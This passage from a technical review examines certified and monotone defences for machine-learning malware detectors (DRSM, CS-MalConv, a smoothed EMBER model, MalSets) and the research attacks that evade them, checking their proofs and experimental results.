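Gibert, Zizzo and Le (2023), in *Certified robustness of static deep learning-based malware detectors*, fix the size of a piece instead, so larger files have more votes. Gibert and five co-authors extended this work in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, using pieces of 512 to 4,096 bytes. A Windows program consists of headers followed by sections, which hold code, data and so on. Before cutting up the file, the extended version pads the headers and each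 section with zeros until their lengths are multiples of the piece size, so that every section starts a new piece. The version built on MalConv is called CS-MalConv.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert Llauradó, Zizzo and colleagues, 2024) presents a third design, a practical defence. According to Ponte and colleagues, each piece is a set share of the file, such as 10%, taken in order in one version and from random places in the other. The certificates below don't apply to this design when an attacker adds content, because a longer file changes the size of every piece.

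### The certificate for replaced bytes

Suppose a detector uses pieces of z bytes, and an attacker overwrites p consecutive bytes of a malicious file. The overwritten stretch can touch at most

Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1

pieces, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The extra piece is there because the stretch may start partway through one. In the worst case, every piece it touches switches from malicious to benign. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the malicious lead falls by two. Both DRSM and CS-MalConv count a tie as malicious, so the file stays flagged if

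malicious votes − benign votes ≥ 2Δ

A hypothetical malicious program of 40,800 bytes, split into 512-byte pieces, gets 80 votes. If 60 are malicious and 20 benign, the lead is 40. Overwriting 9,000 consecutive bytes can touch at most 19 pieces, so the worst result is 41 malicious votes to 39 benign. The certificate covers up to 9,728 consecutive bytes, almost a quarter of the file.

The certificate can cover this many bytes only because they are all in one place. An attacker who changed a single byte in each of 21 malicious pieces could, in the worst case, reverse the verdict. RS-Del's certificates cover far fewer bytes but hold wherever the edits are in the file.

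### Added content

Appended bytes create new pieces, and each new piece that votes benign lowers the lead by one. Appended bytes also fill the last piece of the original file, which is usually only partly full, and may switch its vote, which lowers the lead by two. Appending p bytes can therefore lower the lead by at most ⌈p/z⌉ + 2. In the example, the certificate covers 19,456 appended bytes, nearly half the length of the file. RS-Del's limit was 138 bytes at a deletion rate of 99.5%.

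The theorem in the extended paper requires a lead of only ⌈p/z⌉ + 1, which is one vote too few. Suppose a file has three malicious votes and one benign vote, and one of the malicious votes comes from the last piece, which is one byte short of full. Appending 512 bytes can switch that vote to benign and add a new piece that is also benign, leaving two malicious votes and three benign ones. The theorem would have certified this file. The error makes little difference to files with hundreds of pieces. DRSM requires a lead of 2Δ for every kind of change, which is more than appended content needs.

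Bytes inserted in the middle of a file are harder to handle because they shift everything after them. This changes the contents of every later piece, so a single byte inserted near the start could change almost every vote. Saha and colleagues include insertions among the changes they defend against, but their bound counts only the pieces that the new bytes overlap, so DRSM's proof covers replaced and appended bytes but not insertions. They acknowledge the shift when they discuss an attack that exploits it. Gibert and colleagues claim certificates for their 2023 detector only for replaced and appended bytes.

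The added zeros in CS-MalConv solve part of the problem. If an attacker creates a new section or extends an existing one, every other section still starts a new piece, so the votes from those sections stay the same. The proof doesn't cover content inserted in the middle of a section. It also assumes that the added content is the only difference between the two files, but creating a section also means editing the header, and each header piece that changes can narrow the winning margin by two more votes.

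Certificates of this kind cannot cover an attacker who adds more content than the malware already had, because the new pieces can outvote the original ones even if all of those were classified as malicious. Majority voting relies on the *share* of malicious pieces, which added content lowers, so it loses the advantage of MalConv's max pooling. A detector could instead flag any file with at least, say, 20 pieces classified as malicious. Appended content could then reduce the count by at most one, but large legitimate programs might reach 20 through classification errors alone.

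### Tests of DRSM

Saha and colleagues retrained a MalConv, already trained on EMBER programs, on VTFeed and on PACE, a set of about 31,000 programs they collected in 2022. They tested only on PACE. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of test files that a model correctly classifies and certifies against a change of the stated size. The last three columns give evasion rates for white-box attacks on 200 malicious files that the model had detected. The attacks append up to 10 KB, insert bytes by extending the header, or move pieces of code (the Disp attack). All figures are percentages.

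| Model | Accuracy | Certified, 200 KB | Certified, 400 KB | Evasion: append | Evasion: extend header | Evasion: Disp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 98.6 | – | – | 82.5 | 98.0 | 89.5 |
| DRSM-4 | 98.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 10.0 | 72.0 | 42.0 |
| DRSM-8 | 97.8 | 40.9 | 18.9 | 7.0 | 78.0 | 35.5 |
| DRSM-12 | 95.9 | 32.9 | 24.2 | 1.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| DRSM-16 | 93.3 | 31.8 | 17.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
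| DRSM-20 | 91.2 | 47.1 | 28.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| DRSM-24 | 90.2 | 45.1 | 26.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The paper's text gives a certified accuracy of 37% to 64% for a 200 KB change, but the figures shown here are lower because they come from its detailed results.

Certified accuracy is low partly because many files have too few votes. Even a two-byte change can cross a boundary and alter two pieces, so a certificate needs a lead of at least four votes. Under DRSM-4, only a file longer than 1.5 MB can have four votes. A file that fits inside one piece has a single vote, so DRSM then works as an ordinary classifier. This probably explains why appending 10 KB could still defeat DRSM-4.

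Extending the header was the most successful attack on DRSM-4 and DRSM-8, which is expected because the proof doesn't cover insertions. It is less clear why evasion fell sharply between 8 and 12 pieces. The 12-piece model may just flag files more readily, and readers can't rule this out because Saha and colleagues report no false positive rates.

None of the attacks was designed to defeat the vote. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the size of the pieces could try to change something in every piece. They also ran GAMMA, which evaded the DRSM models at most 4% of the time, but it evaded ordinary MalConv only 24% of the time. In the RS-Del experiments, GAMMA succeeded against MalConv on at least 76% of files, so the version Saha and colleagues ran was weak.

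Saha and colleagues also tested a non-negative MalConv, which did poorly. Appended bytes evaded it 23.5% of the time, and GAMMA evaded it 45.5% of the time. However, they describe constraining only the last layer and using a softmax output, which Fleshman and colleagues had warned against. The results are therefore weak evidence about a network with every layer constrained and a single output. Gibert and colleagues left the non-negative MalConv out of their own comparison because the public copy had been trained with softmax.

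### Tests of CS-MalConv

The extended paper uses BODMAS, a collection of Windows programs from August 2019 to September 2020. Gibert and his co-authors kept the 77,000 programs of up to 1 MB, and they trained on older files and tested on newer ones. With 512-byte pieces, CS-MalConv classified 96.1% of the test files correctly, compared with 97.0% for ordinary MalConv. Its certified accuracy was as follows:

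| Size of change, as a share of the file | Replaced bytes | Added bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 30% | 80.5% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 80% | 0% | 65.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

(The figures for added bytes rest on the theorem that is one vote short, so they are slightly too high.)

The team then attacked 500 malicious files with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates the added content and keeps the versions that the detector rates as most benign. The table shows the share of malware detected. The last column shows the share that the certificate guarantees will be detected after changes of that size.

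| Attack | MalConv | CS-MalConv | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 96.8% | – |
| Append and fill unused space, 10,000 bytes | 85.0% | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| Insert 4,096 bytes after the headers | 35.6% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| GAMMA, ten benign sections | 26.2% | 96.2% | 93.4% |
| Extend existing sections | 22.2% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| All of these methods combined | 33.0% | 85.2% | 81.6% |

The combined attack evaded ordinary MalConv on about 65% of the files it had detected, and CS-MalConv on about 12%. These are the best results of any voting method in this setting, but the additions must mostly have been much smaller than the files, because otherwise the guaranteed figures would be close to zero. In a separate test, detection fell sharply once the added content was as large as the original file, which Gibert and his co-authors call a key vulnerability of their scheme.

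They also report that CS-MalConv withstands these attacks better than RS-Del does. However, they say they set RS-Del to delete 3% of each file's bytes, whereas Huang and colleagues deleted 97% in their attack tests and kept 3%. If that is accurate, they compared CS-MalConv with a much weaker defence than the one Huang and colleagues proposed.

In the benchmark by Ponte and colleagues, which includes much larger additions, voting over pieces usually didn't help a good network. MalConv's robustness score fell from 0.18 to 0.11 with both fixed-size pieces and 12 equal pieces. BBDNN's fell from 0.79 to 0.58 with fixed-size pieces and to 0.52 with 12 equal pieces. As with deletion, the voting versions did worse despite having an easier test. Voting helped two networks that had almost no robustness without it, including AvastConv, which rose from 0.01 to 0.19 with either kind of piece.

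### How large a piece should be

Smaller pieces give stronger certificates. A 10,000-byte file has three 4,096-byte pieces, and an attacker who changes bytes on both sides of one boundary may switch two of the three votes. With 512-byte pieces, the same file has 20 votes. For CS-MalConv, certified accuracy against replacing 40% of a file was 62.5% with 512-byte pieces and 49.1% with 4,096-byte pieces.

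On the other hand, a small piece contains less of the program. Saha and colleagues say DRSM's accuracy fell from 98.2% with 4 pieces to 90.2% with 24 because smaller pieces are less likely to contain enough evidence of malice. Yet CS-MalConv lost only one percentage point with pieces about 160 times smaller than those in DRSM-24. The number of votes may explain part of the difference. A 200 KB file gets about 400 votes under CS-MalConv, so errors on single pieces tend to average out, but only three under DRSM-24. The two teams also used different data.

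Majority voting can also miss malware, whatever the size of the pieces. If a criminal hides a small amount of malicious code in a large legitimate program, most of the pieces are harmless, and an accurate classifier will vote that they are. DRSM also gives a piece of stored data the same weight as the piece with the header, although the header piece is often more informative.

### Certificates for altered features

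The smoothed EMBER detector in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, from April 2026, removes a random 20% of the feature groups from each copy and adds Gaussian noise to 10% of the remaining features. From the votes, it calculates p, a lower confidence bound on the share that the winning verdict would get over all possible copies. It then reports a certified radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the size of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. R is a straight-line distance between feature vectors. In the paper's example, 90 of 100 copies look malicious, p is about 0.78 and σ is 0.3, which gives a radius of 0.23.

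This formula comes from work on images, and its proof requires Gaussian noise on every input. Here, each feature reaches the classifier unaltered in 72% of the copies. If the classifier's verdict depends mainly on whether one feature exceeds a threshold, an attacker can move that feature just across the threshold and switch most of the votes with a change far smaller than R. The radius is therefore not a valid certificate.

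The radius would also be too small to be useful. With σ at 0.3, even a unanimous vote of 50 copies gives a radius of just under 0.3. One of the EMBER features is the file's size in bytes, and the paper doesn't mention rescaling the features. Without rescaling, appending a single byte would move the file by a distance of at least 1.

The experiments used 26,452 malicious programs, plus benign ones from Windows, GitHub and other sources. On unmodified files, the smoothed detector and an ordinary boosted-tree model were both 99.8% accurate. The only real attack was PyMetaEngine, a tool that rewrites a program's code without changing what it does. It barely affected either model. The ordinary model still detected 99.80% of the rewritten malware, and the smoothed detector 99.86%. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that such rewriting seriously weakens ordinary detectors.

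The smoothed model outperformed the ordinary one only after the researchers added synthetic noise to the feature vectors of the rewritten programs. With noise in 40% of the feature groups, the ordinary model detected 84.1% and the smoothed one 99.6%. The altered vectors may not match any working program, and the smoothed model had been trained on the same kind of noise. The researchers did not test an attacker who added content or searched for the model's weaknesses.

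### The voting methods compared

CS-MalConv offers the largest certificates against an attacker who only adds content. It took 0.05 seconds per file on an ordinary processor, about four times as long as MalConv alone. With larger pieces, of 32 KB, MalConv ran as fast as the undefended network in the benchmark of Ponte and colleagues. But doubling the size of the malware is easy and may be enough to evade CS-MalConv. In the RS-Del experiments, the GAMMA attack typically added about 2 MB.

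The accuracy figures below come from different datasets, so each should be compared only with the undefended model in brackets.

| Method | Changes the proof covers | Size covered | Accuracy (undefended) | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-Del, 99.5% deletion | Any byte edits, anywhere, with 95% confidence | Median of 137 bytes | 96.5% (98.9%) | 1,000 copies for a verdict, 4,000 more for a certificate |
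| DRSM-8 | One replaced stretch, or appended bytes | 250 KB, for 41% of files | 97.8% (98.6%) | Up to 8 pieces |
| CS-MalConv, 512-byte pieces | One replaced stretch, or bytes added at the end of the file or of a section | 20% of the file replaced, for 88% of files; 50% added, for about 86% | 96.1% (97.0%) | One vote per 512 bytes, about 4 times MalConv's running time |
| *Towards Certified Malware Detection* | None, because the formula doesn't fit the noise | – | 99.8% (99.8%) | 50 copies |

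## MalSets: a monotone Android detector tested against twelve others

MalConv's max pooling keeps the strongest response to any part of a file, so new pieces can't outvote the original ones as they can under majority voting. Herzog and colleagues apply the same idea to Android apps. Their detector, MalSets, treats an app as a set of strings and keeps the strongest evidence from any of them. They tested it and twelve other detectors on the same apps under the same attacks.

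### Sums and largest values

Herzog and colleagues derive MalSets from DeepDrebin, whose first layer adds up a column of 200 learned numbers for each of the 10,000 listed features that the app contains:

r = sum of the columns w_s for every feature s in the app

Each of the 200 totals is called a *channel*. Some channels raise the malware score and others lower it. The table below shows two invented channels for a malicious app to which an attacker adds two features.

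| Feature | Channel 1 (suspicious) | Channel 2 (harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| Sends text messages | 3 | 0 |
| Reads the contact list | 2 | 0 |
| *Added:* advertising library | −2 | 2 |
| *Added:* link to a help page | −2 | 1 |
| Sum, before → after | 5 → 1 | 0 → 3 |
| Largest value, before → after | 3 → 3 | 0 → 2 |

Suppose the final layer subtracts channel 2 from channel 1, and the detector flags scores of 2 or more. With sums, the score falls from 5 to −2. The additions cancel most of the suspicious evidence in channel 1 and build up harmless evidence in channel 2. Both effects occurred when Herzog and colleagues attacked DeepDrebin. The share of apps in which a typical suspicious channel was active fell from 28% to 13%, while the share for a typical harmless channel rose from 18% to 29%.

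Taking the largest value prevents the cancellation, because added content cannot bring channel 1 below 3. But the added content still raises channel 2 to 2, and the final layer subtracts channel 2, so the score falls from 3 to 1 and the malware passes. The final layer must therefore be monotone too. It can ignore channel 2, which leaves the score at 3, but it cannot subtract it.

For an app with the set of strings S, MalSets computes

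f(S) = b + w₁r₁(S) + … + w₂₀₀r₂₀₀(S), where rⱼ(S) = the largest φⱼ(s) for any string s in S

Here φ is a small network that turns one string into 200 numbers, none of them negative, and every weight w is positive. If an attacker adds a set of strings o, the score changes by

w₁ · max(0, r₁(o) − r₁(S)) + … + w₂₀₀ · max(0, r₂₀₀(o) − r₂₀₀(S))

No term can be negative, so the score can't fall. The network φ can have negative weights, because it processes each string separately and an added string doesn't affect the numbers for the others. (In DeepDrebin, features already mix in the first layer, which is why constraining only the last layer failed there.)

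This formula also lets a white-box attacker rank every available piece of harmless code by its effect on the MalSets score in about a million operations, compared with about a billion for DeepDrebin. The ranking is exact, but it doesn't help the attacker because, for a typical app, about two thirds of the pieces leave the score unchanged and the rest raise it.

The general design comes from *Deep Sets* (2017), by Zaheer and colleagues. It transforms each member of a set separately, adds up the results and passes the total to a final network. According to *Representation Learning with Multisets* (2019), Zaheer and colleagues noted that taking the largest value instead of the sum worked better in practice.

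### A spam filter that judged parts of a message separately

*Multiple-instance learning* treats each example as a bag of items and labels the bag positive if at least one item is positive. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam Filters*, used it against the attack that Lowd and Meek had described. Their most successful version divided the words of a message into three groups: words typical of spam, words typical of legitimate mail, and neutral words. It estimated the probability p that each group was spam, and combined them as

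P(spam) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Good words go into the legitimate group, so they can't dilute the evidence in the spam group. Jorgensen and colleagues added 500 good words to half of the spam messages in each test set, with precision fixed at 90%. The filter's detection rate fell from 96.3% to 92.7%, while ordinary logistic regression's fell from 98.6% to 56.7%.

The filter's performance depended heavily on how it divided each message. A version that cut each message in half fell from 97.2% to 67.3% when good words were appended, and to 50.6% when they were scattered through the text.

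Even the three-group filter was not monotone, because added good words could still lower the legitimate group's probability of being spam, which counts towards the total. Jorgensen and colleagues considered every version defeated for practical purposes when the attacker knew the training data and the selected features, and added every useful good word to all the spam. Discarding the legitimate and neutral groups made the filter immune to added good words, but its detection rate then never exceeded 75.7%, an early measurement of how well a filter can detect spam when it ignores harmless evidence.

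MalSets treats each string as a separate item, which is the finest possible division, so an attacker has no larger group of strings to dilute.

### Strings that appear after training

A fixed list of features becomes outdated as developers and criminals write new apps. In Herzog and colleagues' data, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never appeared in the training year. The list of 10,000 features covered only about 27% of the strings in a typical test app. A detector with a fixed list ignores any string that isn't on it, including new signs of malware.

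MalSets instead converts every string into 3,072 numbers with a text encoder, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which Herzog and colleagues did not train further. Similar strings generally get similar numbers, so φ can respond to a new network address or component name that resembles ones in its training data.

OpenAI released this encoder in 2024, during the period covered by the test, so its training data might have included text about malware that was meant to be new to the detector. To check this, Herzog and colleagues tried three older encoders in the version of the detector without a monotone final layer. At its best settings, each scored about as well as the OpenAI encoder or slightly better. One of the three has no learned language model and simply breaks a string into short runs of characters and assigns each run to one of a fixed number of slots. With 128 slots, it scored 49.1, compared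 with 48.1 for the OpenAI encoder. The detector therefore doesn't seem to need an encoder that captures what the strings mean, and a vendor could do the encoding on its own computers.

Hashing can break monotonicity when different features share a slot, as it does in EMBER. It doesn't cause this problem in MalSets because the detector encodes each string separately before combining the results.

### The benchmark

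Herzog and colleagues used an extended version of the Hypercube dataset, which contains 224,965 apps that appeared on Google Play from 2021 to 2024. About one in ten is malware, which here means that at least two antivirus products on VirusTotal flag it.

Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) explain the choices behind Hypercube in *Beyond the TESSERACT*. Two detections is the lowest threshold that gives reasonably stable labels. A higher threshold discards borderline apps and can make the remaining malware easier to recognise. When the researchers rebuilt an older dataset with a threshold of two instead of fifteen, the average F1 of one leading detector fell from 0.84 to 0.77. Hypercube uses a single app store because a detector can score well by learning to tell stores apart if the malware comes from one and the benign apps from another.

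Each detector trained on all the apps from 2021. Each month from January 2022, it scored the new apps, received the correct labels for the 400 it was least certain about, and was updated. Herzog and colleagues used the first six months to choose settings and reported results for the remaining 30, from July 2022 to December 2024. The twelve other detectors all used the same 10,000 Drebin features.

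The attackers could add up to 100 pieces of code to each malicious app, chosen from 33,280 pieces that earlier researchers had collected from harmless apps for transplantation attacks. The table gives average evasion rates for the detectors without a monotone design.

| Attacker | What the attacker knows | How it chooses code to add | Average evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind random | Nothing about the detector | At random | 62.3% |
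| Informed random | Which features the detector reads | At random, from pieces that add a visible feature | 82.8% |
| AdvDroidZero | Features and scores | A search guided by the scores | 61.3% |
| EvadeDroid | Features and scores | At random, keeping a piece only if the score drops | 89.5% |
| White-box | The whole model | The piece that lowers the score most at each step | 96.4% |

A blind attacker, who knows nothing about the detector, can evade most of the detectors more than half the time by adding up to 100 random pieces of harmless code. Sec-SVM's bounded weights didn't help at this number of additions. The blind attacker evaded it 68.5% of the time and the ordinary Drebin SVM 66.8% of the time.

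### What each change contributed

Herzog and colleagues turned DeepDrebin into MalSets one step at a time. F1 is out of 100 here, so DeepDrebin's earlier 0.375 appears as 37.5. "Clean" means without an attack, and the last column shows results against the white-box attacker.

| Version | Strings it reads | How it combines them | Clean F1 | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | 10,000 features | Sum | 37.5 | 100% |
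| Deep Sets network with new training settings | 10,000 features | Sum | 40.9 | 99.9% |
| Largest value instead of sum | 10,000 features | Largest | 45.7 | 99.5% |
| Text encoder added | 10,000 features | Largest | 42.9 | 97.1% |
| All strings allowed | All | Largest | 48.1 | 96.5% |
| Monotone final layer added (MalSets) | All | Largest | 38.4 | 0% |
| MalSets with sums | All | Sum | 36.3 | 0% |

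Taking the largest value raised clean F1 by about 5 points but barely slowed the white-box attacker. With the same 10,000 features, the text encoder lowered F1 by almost 3 points but made all five attackers less successful. AdvDroidZero's evasion rate, for example, fell from 76.2% to 32.4%. Letting the detector read every string then raised F1 by about 5 points. It also gave attackers more options, because the number of pieces of code with distinct effects on the detector rose from 3,143 to 7,694, but four of the five attackers still succeeded less often.

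The last row of the table suggests that max pooling explains little of MalSets' advantage over simpler monotone models. With sums and a linear final layer, the formula for the score reduces to

f(S) = b + sum of c(s) for every string s in S, where c(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w₂₀₀φ₂₀₀(s)

No c(s) is negative, so this is a linear model with non-negative weights. It has the same form as the simplest models of Fleshman and colleagues, except that it computes each weight from the string's text. It scored 36.3, 2.1 points below MalSets. A non-negative version of Drebin, also linear, scored 23.6.

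The text encoder can't explain most of that gap either. A monotone version that took the largest value but used the plain 10,000 features without a text encoder scored 36.9. The training method is a likely explanation, because both of these versions were trained the same way and the non-negative Drebin was not. Their training method gives extra weight to mistakes on malware and updates the detector each month on the 400 new labels alone. When Herzog and colleagues trained MalSets with DeepDrebin's settings, its F1 in the six tuning months fell from 76.9 to 65.8. The older monotone models might therefore improve considerably with better training.

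### Scores with and without attacks

The strongest earlier detector was DRMD. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts and penalises wrong ones. Malware counts about ten times as much as benign apps, and newer apps count more than older ones. DRMD can decline to classify an app and refer it to an analyst, but Herzog and colleagues switched this off so that every detector classified every app.

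In the table below, "+" marks a non-negative version. The last two columns show F1 when the white-box attacker disguises all the malware from January 2022 onwards and the disguised apps are included in the monthly retraining. In the first of these columns, the attacker stops once the detector classifies an app as benign. In the second, the attacker continues until the detector is so confident the app is benign that the app is unlikely to be selected for labelling.

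| Detector | Clean F1 | White-box evasion | F1, attacker stops early | F1, attacker continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 30.5 | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Drebin+ | 23.6 | 0% | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| Sec-SVM | 26.9 | 100% | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 38.1 | 100% | 9.1 | 5.4 |
| MonoGBT (monotone boosted trees) | 23.9 | 0% | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 100% | 17.4 | 17.7 |
| DeepDrebin+ | 13.1 | 0% | 13.1 | 13.1 |
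| DRMD | 43.6 | 100% | 32.3 | 34.1 |
| MalSets without the monotone layer | 48.1 | 96.5% | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% | 38.4 | 38.4 |

The zeros in the evasion column follow from the design of the monotone detectors. Any other result would have meant a bug in the software, so running more attacks of this kind can't strengthen the case for MalSets. The experiment does measure how well each detector works when its guarantee holds.

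By that measure, MalSets is the best of the monotone detectors in the table, 14.5 points ahead of MonoGBT. Without an attack, however, it trails DRMD by 5 points and its own unconstrained version by almost 10. It beats ten of the twelve earlier detectors, but its lead over three of them (LightGBM, a random forest and a neural network called HCC) is at most 0.3 points, less than the variation between training runs. The claim of "state-of-the-art performance" in the paper's abstract is therefore true only under attack.

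All the scores are low. A detector that caught 38% of the malware, and whose alarms were correct 38% of the time, would have an F1 of 38. About 9.5% of the test apps are malware, so flagging every app would score about 17, which is higher than DeepDrebin+'s score.

MalSets is the better choice only if enough of the malware is disguised. If the disguised apps never enter retraining, the white-box attack lowers the unconstrained version's F1 to 2.3 and DRMD's to zero. These figures imply that MalSets overtakes DRMD once attackers disguise about 15% of the malware, and its unconstrained version once they disguise about a quarter.

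Retraining on disguised malware narrows the gap considerably, cutting evasion of the unconstrained version from 96.5% to 24.5%. If the attacker stops early, MalSets leads by only 1.7 points, which could be chance with five training runs of each. Its lead grows to 8 points if the attacker continues. This attacker keeps most of the disguised apps out of the batch sent for labelling, so the unconstrained detector has fewer of them to learn from.

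### The cost of monotonicity

Herzog and colleagues say MalSets loses the least performance, in relative terms, for its robustness. The monotone constraint reduced its F1 by 20.2%, compared with 22.8% for Drebin, 37.2% for boosted trees and 64.9% for DeepDrebin. But Drebin lost fewer points than MalSets (6.9 against 9.7). The version of MalSets restricted to 10,000 features had a smaller relative loss, 18.4%, but a lower score of 35.0. A small relative loss is not much of an advantage in itself, because users' protection depends on the detection that remains.

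Part of the loss is unavoidable for a given list of features. A monotone detector can't flag malware without also flagging any benign app that has all of the malware's visible features, as with the installer and the downloader in the boosted-trees example. Herzog and colleagues report that for 32% of the malware, a benign app could have all the same visible features when the detector reads 10,000 features. The share falls to 14% when it reads 100,000 and 3% when it reads every string.

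The share falls because more malicious apps have something distinctive about them when the list is longer. A single unusual component name is enough to prevent a match, but a name that occurs in only one malicious app doesn't help a detector much unless it resembles something in the training data. Without a match, detection is mathematically possible, but the detector still has to learn which of the new strings are suspicious.

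The scores support this. A monotone detector that used the text encoder and 100,000 fixed features scored 38.6, essentially the same as MalSets, although a benign app could match far more of the malware. A version that used the same features without the text encoder scored 40.5, the highest clean F1 of any monotone detector in the study and about 2 points above MalSets. MonoGBT also improved with the longer list, but only to 28.2.

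MalSets has one advantage over these two versions, in that its confidence is a better guide to which of its verdicts are wrong. This matters when analysts can check only 400 apps a month. On Herzog and colleagues' measure of this, where lower is better, MalSets scored 6.7, compared with 7.9 for the 100,000-feature version with the encoder and 8.6 for the one without. The unconstrained version of MalSets scored 4.2, better than all three, so the monotone constraint makes a detector's confidence less reliable as well as lowering its F1.

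### One app store and one training year

All these results come from Google Play apps and detectors first trained on 2021 data. When Chow and colleagues trained DeepDrebin on Google Play apps and tested it on apps from other stores, its F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.25. They also found that rankings can depend on the year. On one older dataset, MalScan beat both Drebin and HCC when trained on 2017 and tested on 2018, but lost to both in each of the three earlier pairs of years. They call this "temporal luck" and recommend averaging over several training periods. The MalSets study reduces the role of chance with thirty months of testing and five training runs, but every run starts from the same training year.

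DRMD's results show how much the scores depend on the data. McFadden and colleagues tested it on an earlier version of Hypercube, with 159,839 apps from 2021 to 2023 and a threshold of four antivirus detections instead of two. DRMD scored 60.8 there without retraining, but 43.6 in the MalSets study with monthly retraining. In that earlier test, the best of three simpler detectors beat DRMD by 3.7 points. The 5-point gap between DRMD and MalSets on clean apps could easily change with another dataset.

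Herzog and colleagues also simulated part of the attacks, using a stored record of the features that each piece of code adds instead of building and running the modified apps. Some of those apps might have failed to build, as 10 to 27% did when Pierazzi and colleagues carried out real transplants, so the evasion rates for the unprotected detectors may be somewhat too high. The zero rate for MalSets doesn't depend on this, because its proof requires only that the added code leave the app's existing strings in place.

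## Attacks that remain possible

The proof for monotone classifiers assumes that the attacker only adds content, that additions never lower a feature's value, that the score never falls when a feature's value rises, and that the detector flagged the original malware. Certificates also assume that the attacker's change stays within a size limit. An attacker can get around a defence by breaking any of these assumptions or by corrupting the detector's training data.

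### Hiding malicious evidence

A monotone score can fall when a feature disappears, and attackers can usually hide features without changing what the malware does. They can pack the program, compressing or encrypting it so that a static detector can analyse little except the unpacking code. They can also obfuscate it, disguising names, text and function calls so that the detector no longer recognises them.

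*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that both adds and hides content in working Android apps. In tests on samples of 100 malicious apps, a white-box attacker got every app past Drebin by changing one feature on average, and past Sec-SVM by changing about six. An attacker who saw only the detector's score got 94% past Drebin and 96% past Sec-SVM within ten submissions.

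Earlier researchers had mostly checked that a modified app would install and start. Scano and colleagues also ran 50 of the apps on a phone, before and after modification, and compared the sensitive function calls each version made. In 46 cases, the modified app still made the original's calls. Allowing for the apps that failed this test, they estimate evasion rates of 86% against Drebin and 88% against Sec-SVM.

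Commercial products did better but still performed poorly. On VirusTotal, the average share of about 70 antivirus engines that flagged an app fell from 27% to 13%, or about nine engines. Just re-signing the apps with a new certificate lowered the share to 22%.

Scano and colleagues attacked the commercial engines, Drebin, Sec-SVM and two other research detectors, none of which is known to be monotone or certified. They don't report how much of their success came from hiding content and how much from adding it, which matters because additions would not help against a monotone detector. Their tool can hide component names, function calls and web addresses, but not requested permissions, hardware or intents, so a monotone detector would still have the last three as evidence. That might not be enough to detect the malware, since Sec-SVM did much worse when Demontis and colleagues restricted it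 to manifest features.

Herzog and colleagues did not test MalSets against hidden features, but its design suggests what would happen. Each of its 200 channels takes its value from a single string, called its witness. Hiding the witness lowers the channel to the next-highest value, while hiding any other string has no effect on it. In the earlier invented example, where two suspicious strings had the values 3 and 2, hiding the stronger one lowers the largest value from 3 to 2 but lowers the sum from 5 to 2. MalSets therefore benefits when several strings signal the same thing. If only one does, hiding it removes all the evidence in that channel.

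Herzog and colleagues describe removing malicious features without breaking the malware as an open problem, but elsewhere in the paper they call removal and obfuscation feasible and cite DroidBreaker. The two statements are compatible if "remove" in the first means giving up the function itself. Malware that steals money through text messages has to send them, but its author can hide the call that does so from a static detector.

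Other monotone detectors have already failed when the evidence of malware was hidden. The non-negative MalConv missed almost all the recompiled malware, and the monotone PDF trees failed when the exploit was moved. Obfuscation is less effective when it isn't tailored to the detector. DexGuard barely affected detection in the tests by Demontis and colleagues. DroidBreaker selects the changes that matter most to its target detector, and it became much less effective when Scano and colleagues switched off this selection.

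### Additions that break the feature map

Additions can still defeat a monotone model if they lower a feature, as with byte histograms and MalConv's padding, or if they push malicious code past the point where the detector stops reading. Monotone trees with yes-or-no features avoid these problems, and so does MalSets, provided that the extractor still returns every string it returned before the addition. A scanner that stops at a time or size limit may not meet that condition, however well the model is trained.

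### Changes larger than the guarantee covers

Sec-SVM guarantees only that a few additions won't be enough to evade it, and the voting methods certify changes only up to some number of bytes. DroidBreaker's white-box edits enlarged an app by only 0.17% on average, but that still meant adding about 10,000 bytes, more than 70 times RS-Del's median certificate of 137 bytes. RS-Del's figure comes from Windows programs, not Android apps, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale.

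*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for useful additions. Using a stand-in detector that the attacker has trained, its program learns by trial and error which pieces of harmless code to add to an app and when to submit the app to the real detector. The real detector returns only a verdict, and the program can submit each app up to 20 times.

Across seven Android detectors and three sets of features, the program got 78.8% of the malware past detection, compared with 59.4% when it chose its actions at random. When the stand-in had the same design and features as the target, the rate was 96.6% overall and 98.2% against Sec-SVM. The rate was 73.0% when the stand-in and target differed in design, features and training year, so keeping a detector's design secret gives limited protection.

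None of the seven detectors was monotone or certified. The attack only adds code, so the proof implies that its evasion rate against a detector like MalSets would be zero.

The rates for the other detectors may be too high, because McFadden and colleagues used records of the features that each piece of code adds instead of rebuilding the apps. When Scano and colleagues tried to rebuild apps with the transplantation software of Pierazzi and colleagues, it built only 4 of 100 for the attack on Drebin and none for the attack on Sec-SVM. After two repairs, every app built and ran, but only 32 of the 50 they examined (38 according to their text) still made the original's function calls. The software was sensitive to the versions of the Android tools, so these failures don't show that the original experiment was wrong.

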